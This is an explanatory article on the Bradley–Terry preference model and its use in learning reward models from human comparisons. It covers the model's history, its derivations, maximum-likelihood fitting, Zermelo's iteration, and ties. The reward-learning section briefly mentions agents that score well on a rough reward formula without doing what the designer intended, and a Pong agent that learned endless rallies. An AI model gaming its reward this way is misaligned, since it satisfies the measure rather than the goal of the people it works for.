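# Bradley–Terry models for learning rewards from human comparisons of items, trajectories and moments in time

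## What is the Bradley–Terry model, and why train agents on comparisons?

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model of choices between two things. It assigns each item in a collection a number, and the numbers for any two items determine the probability that one will win a comparison with the other. Statisticians have used it to rate chess players, wines, fonts and academic journals. Machine learning researchers fit it to people's judgments of an AI system's behavior, then train the system to behave in ways that receive high numbers.

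In its older form the model gives each item i a positive strength p_i. The probability that i beats j is i's share of the two strengths together:

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Suppose three written answers to the same question, A, B and C, have strengths 6, 3 and 1. People then pick A over B with probability 6/9, or about 67%, B over C 75% of the time, and A over C about 86% of the time. Strengths of 60, 30 and 10 would give the same predictions, because only the ratios matter.

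Work on AI mostly uses the logarithms of the strengths. The score of an item is s_i = ln p_i, which can be any real number, and the formula turns into

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

The right-hand side applies the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability, to the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Answers A, B and C have scores of about 1.79, 1.10 and 0, so A leads B by 0.69, which gives 67%, as before. Adding 5 to all three scores would not change the probabilities, so a score of 1.79 has no meaning on its own. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes Bradley and Terry telling readers to judge differences between items on this logarithmic scale.

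Any rule that gives the probability that a person prefers one option to another is a preference model, and Bradley–Terry is among the simplest.

### Where the model came from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of a sample of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he began with the fact that one observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He proposed that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. How often people pick one specimen over another then indicates how far apart the two typical values are. In a companion paper, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he noted that the method needs no correct answers, only the proportions of judgments that go each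 way.

Thurstone's simplest case assumes that impressions of every item vary by the same amount. It uses the cumulative normal distribution where Bradley–Terry uses the logistic function, but Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the two usually produce very similar results in practice.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo arrived at the strength formula while working out how to rate chess players from tournaments in which not every pair of players had met. His paper appeared in 1929 (some bibliographies give 1928) and had little effect. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, calls it "far ahead of its time" and says the field was then mostly dormant for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the formula in 1952, and it is named after them. By Hamilton and colleagues' count, researchers have since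 found more than twenty ways to arrive at it.

The Elo rating system used in chess is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning, ignoring draws. The same odds correspond to a lead of 2.3 in Bradley–Terry scores.

### Agents, rewards and a robot with a cup

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numbers that rate its actions, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. For example, suppose a robot has to carry a cup along a corridor of squares numbered 1 to 5, from square 1 to a table on square 5. At each step it moves one square left or right, but if it moves into the wall at square 1, it stays where it is. One run from the start to the table is called an episode.

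The state is the agent's situation, which here is the number of its square. (A real robot sees only part of its situation, for instance through a camera, and researchers call that partial view an observation.) An action is what the agent does at one step. Here the robot has two actions, left and right. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as always going right or tossing a coin to decide.

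The reward is a number attached to each step. In this example, the robot gets a reward of −1 for every move and an extra 10 for the move that reaches the table. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. A robot that walks straight to the table makes four moves and gets a return of 10 − 4 = 6. One that steps back from square 2 to square 1 along the way makes six moves and gets 4.

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode, and a segment is a short stretch of it, such as the two moves from square 2 to square 4. A segment's partial return is the sum of its rewards. This is −2 for the moves from 2 to 4, and 8 for the moves from 3 to 5, which include the arrival.

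This reward took one sentence to write down, but most goals that people care about are much harder to put into a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of scrambling an egg and cleaning a table. A designer can write a rough formula over the robot's sensor readings, but the agent will often find a way to score well on it without doing what the designer wanted. Even the cup task becomes difficult once the robot has to deal with people. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) considers the request to set a cup down "near you". People can phrase this request in many ways, and the agent can satisfy it in many ways. The colour of the cup should make no difference, and "near" has no precise definition.

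An agent can sometimes learn a task by imitating a person's demonstration. That does not help much when the agent is a machine with many joints and a body nothing like a human one. But people can often recognise a behaviour that they could neither program nor perform, and their judgments can replace the missing reward formula.

### Why compare instead of score?

Those judgments are hard to compare if people give them as marks out of ten, because each person uses the scale differently. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe a lenient reviewer whose marks all fall between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one whose marks all fall between 0 and 0.4. If each rates a different item, the lenient reviewer's item gets the higher mark whatever its quality. Correcting for leniency helps only when the distortion follows a simple pattern, and the distortions of real reviewers often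 don't.

One person's rating scale also shifts over time. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) cites a finding from figure skating that performing one place later in the order raises a skater's percentile by 2% on average. It also cites studies that found drift among the markers of school essays, music performances and clinical exams. A judge who sees two items together doesn't need a stable scale, because they only have to decide which is better.

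The best direct evidence comes from *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), which reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 people in each. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to give every item a number or to pick the larger or better item in each pair. They then converted the numbers into orderings so that they could count errors the same way for both groups.

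| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
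| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing did better than scoring in every row, though the margins varied widely. The taglines and search results had no true answer, so their "error" is how often participants disagreed with one another. Some of the time saved may come from the format, since participants gave one answer per pair when comparing and two when scoring.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by silently scoring each and checking which number is larger. If they did, scores would contain all the information in comparisons and more, because anyone with two scores can work out which is higher.

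However, a choice between two items gives only one bit of information, while a mark out of 100 can take a hundred values. Comparisons are therefore better only when they are accurate enough to make up for the lost information. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before deciding.

Scores can still be informative when the scales behind them are unknown. Wang and Shah consider two reviewers who each rate one of two items, assigned at random. Their scales may be distorted in any way, provided that each reviewer would give the better item the higher mark. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule is guaranteed to beat a coin toss at picking the better item, but that a randomised rule is. It chooses the item with the higher mark with a probability somewhat above one half, which rises with the gap between the marks. The advantage can be arbitrarily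 small, though, and Wang and Shah had careful work such as peer review in mind. They grant that in quick online tasks rankings are often easier and faster to give, and that scores may not agree with the same person's rankings. Judging short clips of an agent is much more like these quick tasks than like peer review.

### The reward-learning loop

People cannot judge every step an agent takes. Training can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. So researchers use a modest number of human judgments to fit a reward model, a function (usually a neural network) that then supplies the rewards in training. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the process into four phases, which repeat:

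1. The agent acts in its environment, at first more or less at random, and the system stores segments of its trajectories.
2. A person looks at pairs of segments and picks the better one of each pair.
3. The researchers fit the reward model to the choices so far, so that the segments people preferred tend to get higher scores. Bradley–Terry supplies the link between scores and choices.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of the predicted reward as possible, and the new policy produces fresh behaviour to compare.

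Christiano and colleagues showed that this loop could work with deep neural networks without taking too much human time. Their clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average question. Contractors could also call two clips equally good or impossible to compare, and the system discarded the pairs they couldn't compare. With 700 comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although they never saw the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents learned a good deal on most of the seven games, but on several they fell well short of agents trained on the real score. The most persuasive demonstration was a task with no ready-made reward, in which a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons that the researchers gave in less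 than an hour.

Collecting comparisons repeatedly during training matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model had not been trained on the situations that the agent reached later. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless rallies.

The same researchers also tested whether comparisons have an advantage apart from being easier for people. They replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward and reported either which clip was better or each clip's exact total reward. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely that a network had trouble predicting them. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better. The benefit to the learning algorithm therefore depends on the task,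 so the more general reason to use comparisons is that people make them more consistently.

### What people compare

The "items" in the formula can be different kinds of things. In chatbot training they are usually complete texts. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer the higher score, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Each answer as a whole gets one score, so the 1952 formula applies unchanged.

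With robots and games, people usually compare segments from different episodes. Recent work of this kind, including *PrefO2O* (2026) and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), still uses Bradley–Terry as the preference model. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, and nobody labels all 4,950 pairs that 100 stored segments make. Christiano and colleagues found that longer segments taught the reward model more per segment but less per frame, and that single frames would have required many more comparisons.

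Unlike finished answers to a shared prompt, segments generally begin in different states, which complicates comparing them. Suppose one clip shows the cup robot going from square 1 to square 3 and another from square 3 to square 5. A viewer will probably prefer the second clip, which ends at the table, although the robot moved equally well in both. The viewer's choice also covers two moves at once, while the agent needs a reward for each move.

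People can also compare two moments of the same episode. The Interactive Agents Team did this because its episodes were five-minute sessions in which a person set an agent whatever tasks came to mind, and two such sessions had too little in common for anyone to say which was better. Raters instead watched one recording and marked where the agent made progress or a mistake. Each mark counted as a preference between a later moment and an earlier one. A rater of the cup robot would mark a move from square 3 to square 4 as progress and a move back to square 3 as a mistake.

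## Why does the model give each item a single number?

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer, clip or moment a single score and predicts every comparison from those scores alone. This is an assumption about how people choose, and it can be false.

### Many pairs, few scores

A collection of n items contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each pair could have its own probability, unrelated to the others. The model predicts all of these probabilities from only n scores. Since only the differences between scores matter, one score can be fixed at zero, which leaves n − 1 free numbers. For 3 items there are 2 free numbers and 3 probabilities, for 10 items there are 9 and 45, and for 100 stored segments there are 99 and 4,950.

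With three or more items, giving each item a single score limits which combinations of probabilities the model can fit. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.75 and B beats C with probability 0.75. A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so A's score must be about 1.10 higher than B's, and B's about 1.10 higher than C's. A's score is then about 2.20 higher than C's, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. If people actually pick A over C 80% of the time, no set of scores fits all three pairs.

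The general rule is that log-odds add along any chain of items:

ln odds(A over C) = ln odds(A over B) + ln odds(B over C)

The same rule, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1955, is equivalent to saying that the odds around any closed loop multiply to one. For the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the odds are 3, 3 and 1/9, and 3 × 3 × 1/9 = 1. The rule also makes circular results equally likely in both directions. The chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.1, or about 5.6%, and the chance of the three opposite results is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.9, which is the same.

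This cycle condition is all we need to give each item a single number. We can pick one item as a reference with a score of zero, and give every other item i a score s_i equal to its log-odds against the reference. By the chain rule, the log-odds of item i over item j are the log-odds of i over the reference plus those of the reference over j. This sum is s_i − s_j, which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

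One argument for the condition starts from a tournament in which A and C never meet. Hamilton and colleagues describe how Thomas Jech proposed in 1983 to compare them through their games against B. A counts as the winner if A beats B and B beats C, and C counts as the winner if C beats B and B beats A. Any other results leave the question open. In the example, the first outcome has a probability of about 56% and the second about 6%, so the odds are again 9 to 1. Jech claimed that this was the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues call "a little bold". His argument is about what to infer when a comparison is missing, but people who compare A with C directly may notice something that neither comparison with B brought out.

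### A stronger demand than transitivity

The cycle condition is easy to confuse with transitivity, the ordinary kind of consistency. A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Real choices vary from one occasion to the next, so researchers use probabilistic versions of this rule, called stochastic transitivity. In the weak version, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. In the strong version, under the same two conditions, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

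Bradley–Terry probabilities always satisfy both versions, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. But probabilities can satisfy both versions without fitting the model. For example, probabilities of 0.75 for A beating B, 0.75 for B beating C and 0.8 for A beating C satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but break the cycle condition. The table shows which probabilities each assumption allows for A beating C when the other two are 0.75.

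| Assumption | Probability that A beats C |
|---|---|
| None | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 50% or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 75% or more |
| Dawkins's threshold model | 87.5% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 90% |
| Thurstone's model with normal noise | 91% |

The models in the last three rows all give each item a single number, but they differ in the curve that converts the gap between two numbers into a probability. Richard Dawkins proposed the threshold model in 1969. Each option has a threshold, and a fluctuating level of excitation determines the choice. The subject picks an option if the level has passed only that option's threshold, and picks at random if it has passed both. The psychologist John Yellott (1977) notes in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that all three models fit Dawkins's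 large collection of paired comparisons very well.

So the model makes two assumptions, and one is much easier to test than the other. If a researcher already knew the first two probabilities exactly, about a hundred comparisons of A with C would usually be enough to tell 90% from 80%, and so to reject a Bradley–Terry score for each item. Telling the Bradley–Terry curve from Thurstone's would take more than 5,000 comparisons.

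A test also needs comparisons that form a loop. If people compare 100 segments only in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third and so on, the model has 99 free gaps between scores to match 99 probabilities, so it fits whatever they choose. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) shows that, for any mixture of pairs and larger sets, scores exist exactly when the choice probabilities around every loop have the same product in both directions, including loops that pass through a larger set. Suppose people choose among A, B and C together, and also compare each of them separately with D. If A beats D more often than B does, but people choose B more often than A from the set of three, then no scores fit, even though nobody compared A with B alone.

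### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave one reason in 1959 to expect people's choices to be this regular. His choice axiom, which covers sets of any size, is the assumption that people choose with the same probabilities whether they choose directly from a list or narrow it to a shortlist first. The probability of choosing a shortlisted item from the full list equals the probability that the choice falls somewhere in the shortlist, multiplied by the probability of choosing that item when only the shortlist is on offer.

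Suppose a labeller who sees all three answers, with strengths 6, 3 and 1, picks A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The labeller then picks A or B 90% of the time. Under the axiom, a labeller who sees only A and B must pick A with probability 0.6/0.9, or about 67%, because 0.9 times that probability must equal the original 60%.

The Bradley–Terry formula follows in three steps:

1. Let T be the full set of items and P_T(i) the probability of choosing item i from it. Let S be any smaller set that contains i. By the axiom, P_S(i) is P_T(i) divided by the sum of P_T(k) over all items k in S.
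2. Let S contain only i and j. Then P(i beats j) = P_T(i) / (P_T(i) + P_T(j)).
3. Call P_T(i) the strength of i and write it as p_i. The result is p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Multiplying all the strengths by the same positive number is the only way to change them without changing the choice probabilities. The derivation also requires every choice to have a nonzero probability.

According to *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020), the axiom is equivalent to a condition that may be easier to judge, namely that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. In the example, A is twice as likely to be chosen as B whether or not C is there. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce defended the axiom only for simple decisions, and expected the result of complicated ones to depend on how people group the options along the way. *Enumerative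 Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023), a mathematics paper that uses Luce's model, mentions "widespread dissatisfaction" with the assumption, and experiments have found people who break it.

Luce's axiom relates choices from larger sets to choices from smaller ones, which creates a further difficulty for reward learning. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out that if people only ever see two items at a time, every possible pattern of choices satisfies the axiom. A researcher who has only pairwise comparisons can therefore test the cycle condition, but not the axiom, which was Luce's reason for believing it.

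### A fixed value plus noise

The other derivation starts from Thurstone's fluctuating impressions. The impression of item i is s_i + X_i, where s_i is its fixed typical value and X_i is random noise, and the item with the stronger impression wins. Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the noise instead has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that Gumbel noise falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)), where exp(y) means e^y. The noise must be independent across items and have the same distribution for each.

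1. The impression of i falls below x when the noise falls below x − s_i. With p_i = e^(s_i), this has probability exp(−p_i e^(−x)).
2. The probability density of an impression of exactly x is the slope of that function, p_i e^(−x) exp(−p_i e^(−x)).
3. Item i wins with an impression of x if the impression of j falls below x. Multiplying the density for i by the probability for j gives p_i e^(−x) exp(−(p_i + p_j) e^(−x)).
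4. This is the fraction p_i / (p_i + p_j) multiplied by the density of a single Gumbel impression with strength p_i + p_j.
5. To get the total probability that i wins, add up over all values of x. Any density adds up to one, so only the fraction p_i / (p_i + p_j) remains.

The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows the logistic curve. The difference between two normal variables is normal, which gives Thurstone's curve instead. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that normal noise does not satisfy Luce's axiom.

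Hamilton and colleagues report an explanation that W. A. Thompson and J. Singh suggested in 1967 for why people's impressions might have Gumbel noise. In this explanation, looking at an item sets off many small stimuli. The noise is approximately normal if the overall impression is the average of these stimuli, but if the strongest stimulus determines the impression, the noise is approximately Gumbel for many common kinds of stimuli. According to *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), models of choice commonly use Gumbel noise for a more practical reason: it approximates normal noise and makes the algebra easier.

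Thurstone, too, suggested trying curves other than the normal to see which fitted best. Yellott remarks that if Thurstone had picked the Gumbel distribution in 1927, he would in effect have discovered Luce's axiom 32 years early. But hardly anyone knew of that distribution at the time.

### What Yellott proved

The derivation shows that Gumbel noise is sufficient for the Bradley–Terry formula, and Yellott asked whether it is also necessary. He considered models in which each item has a fixed value, the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, and the probability of winning rises smoothly with the gap between the two values.

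For pairs alone, the Bradley–Terry model requires only that the difference between two noise terms be logistic, and Gumbel noise is not the only kind with this property. The formula for one known counterexample fills at least a page, and Yellott thought nobody would be tempted to build a theory of choice on it. But because it exists, paired comparisons cannot establish that people's judgments contain Gumbel noise, however well the model fits them.

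But if people also choose from sets of three, Gumbel noise is the only kind that always agrees with Luce's axiom under Yellott's conditions, apart from shifting or stretching the distribution. These conditions include independence, because if the noise in different items can be correlated, choices do not reveal its distribution at all. Yellott also guessed that choices from pairs and triples would always determine the shape of the noise distribution, but later reported a counterexample, which does not affect the result about Gumbel noise.

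Yellott also found a more intuitive condition that singles out the Gumbel distribution. If someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk is instead offered ten identical cups of each, the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. In a model with noise, the person picks the cup that makes the strongest impression, so the choice depends on the strongest of ten impressions of each drink. The chances stay the same for every number of cups only if taking the maximum of several noise terms shifts their distribution without changing its shape. Yellott proved that only Gumbel noise has this property. Requiring the chances to stay the same is a weaker assumption than Luce's axiom, but it implies the axiom when the noise is independent.

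Because Gumbel noise is lopsided, the model can violate Luce's axiom when people pick the worst of three items. Suppose items A, B and C again have strengths of 6, 3 and 1, and people name as worst the item that makes the weakest impression. The model predicts that they name C about 71% of the time. If the axiom also held for choices of the worst item, and the paired comparisons stayed the same, the figure would be 67%. Luce proved that no noise distribution of this kind satisfies the axiom for both best and worst choices unless all the items are equally good. This conflict doesn't arise with two items, because naming one as worse is the same as choosing the other as better.

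### What the number means

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged (although adding a constant to an agent's rewards can change how it behaves), so a score of 0 doesn't mean that an item is neutral or barely acceptable. Two answers whose scores differ by 1.10 could both be excellent or both be terrible, and comparisons alone can't show which.

The scores of two items are comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Otherwise, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show, each connected group has its own independent scale. Chatbot labellers usually compare answers to the same prompt, and such comparisons contain no information about whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another. If a reward model ranks answers to different prompts, the ranking comes from how the network generalises.

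The size of the gap between two scores is also ambiguous. Suppose two labellers think A is better than B by the same amount, but the second is distracted and her impressions are twice as noisy. If the first picks A 75% of the time, the second picks it only about 63% of the time. Fitting the model to each labeller separately gives gaps of 1.10 and 0.55. A third labeller who was as attentive as the first but saw half as much difference between A and B would also give a gap of 0.55. Multiplying all the values and all the noise by the same number changes none of the choices, so a score measures value in units of the labeller's noise.

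Some models include a parameter for the noise in people's choices. In *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal a precision parameter μ multiplied by the difference in their utility, which is how much each option is worth to the person. The probability of picking the better option rises from one half when μ is near zero towards 1 as μ grows. The paper treats μ as something that can be estimated from choices, which is possible because it computes utility from a formula with a limited number of parameters. When every item's score can take any value, μ can't be estimated separately from the scores, and most work on reward learning sets it to 1.

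*Gibbs Sampling with People* lists several sources of noise, including a person's own perception and thinking, and differences between people. So when a reward model learns from a crowd, a large gap between two items may only mean that the crowd agrees. If 95% of labellers slightly prefer the shorter of two summaries, it scores about 3 higher. If 73% strongly prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice, the safe advice scores only about 1 higher.

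### Why reinforcement learning needs one number anyway

A return is a sum of rewards, and a table of pair probabilities doesn't provide rewards to add. The same policy can lead to different episodes by chance, so the algorithm compares policies by their average return, and averaging also requires numbers.

Giving each behaviour a single number also guarantees that the agent has a best option. If people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, an agent that could only produce these three behaviours would have no best option, because people would approve of switching from C to B, from B to A and from A back to C. Single scores cannot form such a cycle, so at least one of the three behaviours always has the highest score.

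A single number is also practical, because a network that takes in one clip and outputs one number can rate a clip that nobody has judged, without comparing it to another clip.

The unknown amount of noise often does little harm for this purpose, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy has the highest average return. This only holds if the noise is the same for all items. If people find some clips harder to judge than others, the scores reflect both how good a clip is and how hard it is to judge.

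Averaging also relies on the gaps between scores in a way that the labellers' comparisons didn't test. In the example with probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.9, the scores of A, B and C are about 2.20, 1.10 and 0. An agent that uses these scores as rewards is indifferent between producing B for certain and tossing a coin between A and C, because both average 1.10. Nobody asked the labellers about that gamble. They might refuse it because they consider A only slightly nicer than B, and C dangerous, and still have made exactly the same choices between pairs.

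## How are the scores estimated, and what do they recover?

So far we have calculated the scores from probabilities we assumed we knew. In practice, a researcher sees only wins and losses and has to estimate the scores from them. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the observed results most probable.

Suppose labellers compare each pair of three answers ten times. A beats B 7 times, B beats C 6 times and A beats C 8 times. Let w_ij be the number of times i beat j. If the choices are independent of one another, the logarithm of the probability of all the results is

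ℓ(s) = Σ w_ij ln P(i beats j)

where the sum covers every pair in both orders. To find its maximum we need its slope in each score. If W_i is the total number of wins for item i, and n_ij the number of comparisons between i and j, the slope is

∂ℓ/∂s_i = W_i − Σ_j n_ij P(i beats j)

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to an item's score is the number of comparisons the item won minus the number that the current scores predict. If answers A, B and C have equal scores, the model predicts 10 wins for each. A actually won 15, B won 9 and C won 6, so the slopes are +5, −1 and −4, and the fit improves if A's score rises and the other two fall. At the maximum, every item's predicted wins equal its actual wins. The log-likelihood has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck.

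### Zermelo's iteration

These equations have no general closed-form solution. Zermelo solved them by repetition in his 1929 paper. His method starts from any positive strengths and replaces each one with

p_i ← W_i / Σ_j [n_ij / (p_i + p_j)]

If all the strengths start at 1, the denominator is 10/2 + 10/2 = 10 for each answer, so the first update gives 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. Each row of the table below adds up to 3, which is only a choice of scale.

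| Round | A | B | C | Predicted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1.66 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 66.9% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 69.0% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
| Converged | 1.79 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 70.9% |

Each round roughly halves the remaining error, and after about ten rounds the first two decimals stop changing. If C's score is 0, B's is 0.44 and A's is 1.33.

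The fitted model predicts that A beats B 70.9% of the time, B beats C 60.9% and A beats C 79.1%, compared with observed figures of 70%, 60% and 80%. They differ because the results slightly break the cycle condition. Odds of 7 to 3 for A over B and 6 to 4 for B over C imply odds of 3.5 to 1 for A over C, but the observed odds were 4 to 1. The estimates are also very uncertain because there are only thirty comparisons. A's lead over B is 0.89 with a standard error of about 0.57, so even the order of those two is uncertain.

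The equations use only the win totals, so quite different results can lead to the same scores. If A had beaten B 9 times, B had beaten C 8 times and A had beaten C 6 times, the totals would still be 15, 9 and 6. The model would still predict 71%, 61% and 79%, far from the observed 90%, 80% and 60%.

*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) shows that Zermelo's update belongs to a family of methods called minorization–maximization. The log-likelihood is hard to maximize directly because the term −ln(p_i + p_j) links the strengths of two items. Replacing this term with its tangent at the current strengths gives a simpler function that equals the log-likelihood at that point and never exceeds it elsewhere. The simpler function has a separate term for each strength, and maximizing it gives exactly Zermelo's update. A step that raises the simpler function also raises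 the likelihood, so the fit never gets worse. The paper uses the same technique to derive algorithms for several extensions of the model.

Zermelo's iteration can be slow on larger problems, as *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same equations into a different update:

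p_i ← Σ_j [w_ij p_j / (p_i + p_j)] / Σ_j [w_ji / (p_i + p_j)]

It reaches the same answer, in some cases more than a hundred times faster. In the example, after two rounds of updating A, B and C in turn, the predicted chance of A beating B is already 71%.

### When the scores run off to infinity

Suppose A beats B in all ten of their comparisons and nobody compares either with anything else. If A's score is 2 higher than B's, this result has a probability of 28%. A lead of 5 raises the probability to 94%, and a lead of 10 raises it to 99.95%. A larger lead always fits better, so no finite scores fit best.

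In 1957, Lester Ford found the exact condition for avoiding this. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, at least one item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this as a property of a graph. If we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, we must be able to reach any item from any other by following the arrows. Once we set one score to zero, a unique finite solution exists exactly when this condition holds.

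Whether a finite solution exists therefore depends on the results as well as on whether the comparisons connect all the items. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that nobody can check the condition until all the results are in. With three answers and one comparison per pair, a finite solution exists only if the results are circular, with each answer winning once, and then all three scores are equal. Under the probabilities fitted above, that would happen about 18% of the time.

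Extra parameters can also diverge. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) considers models with a home advantage. If one group of teams plays the other group only at home and wins every match, the estimated home advantage goes to infinity, because the data can't separate it from skill.

Researchers usually prevent infinite scores by regularisation, which penalises extreme values. A common version subtracts (λ/2) Σ s_i² from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to assuming in advance that the scores follow a bell curve around zero. If A wins all ten comparisons with B, λ = 1 gives A a lead of 2.1 (an 89% chance of winning), λ = 0.1 gives a lead of 3.9 (98%) and λ = 0.01 gives a lead of 5.8 (99.7%). The choices show that A is probably much better than B, but the size of the lead depends heavily on λ. Weakening the penalty can also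 make the computation arbitrarily slow to converge, as *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) shows.

### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, but labellers often want to call two items equally good. The simplest solution is to count a tie as half a win for each item. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) does this on a site where people play two video games built by AI coding agents and vote for the better one. It treats a vote of "both bad" the same way. Half-wins also make finite scores more likely, because each tie adds an arrow in each direction between the two items.

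Other models give ties their own probability. In P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper's 1967 model, a judge declares a tie when two items seem too close to separate. The probability that i wins is p_i / (p_i + θp_j), where θ is at least 1, and the probability of a tie is 1 minus the sum of the two win probabilities. In Roger Davidson's 1970 model, the probabilities of a win for i, a win for j and a tie are proportional to p_i, p_j and ν√(p_i p_j), where ν controls how common ties are.

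The table compares the two models when A is four times as strong as B. It uses θ = 2 and ν = 1 so that equally strong items tie a third of the time in both.

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Odds on A when there is a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 67% | 22% | 11% | 6 to 1 |
| Davidson | 57% | 29% | 14% | 4 to 1 |

In Davidson's model, the odds among decisive results stay at 4 to 1, as in the original formula. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes that this extension respects Luce's axiom. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes it in two steps. The first determines whether there is a winner, and the second determines which item wins by an ordinary Bradley–Terry choice. The Rao–Kupper model doesn't split into these steps.

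A more principled model of ties doesn't always predict better than a makeshift rule. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared Davidson's model with three such rules: counting a tie as a full win for both sides, counting it as half a win for each, and ignoring it. Davidson's model did clearly worse than all three on two standard checks of fit, which the paper calls unexpected. The comparisons were of algorithms' performance on datasets, so the result may not carry over to human judgments. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies both tie models to a method that trains a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Pairs labelled as ties then train the system to give both answers similar rewards.

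### When each answer appears only once

In chatbot training, a typical answer appears in only one comparison, which it either wins or loses, so Ford's condition fails and separate scores for each answer would all diverge. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public chatbot ranking with 1.7 million votes on 130 systems, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per system. Putting N answers in N/2 separate pairs gives far fewer comparisons than the roughly N log N needed to estimate N unrelated scores.

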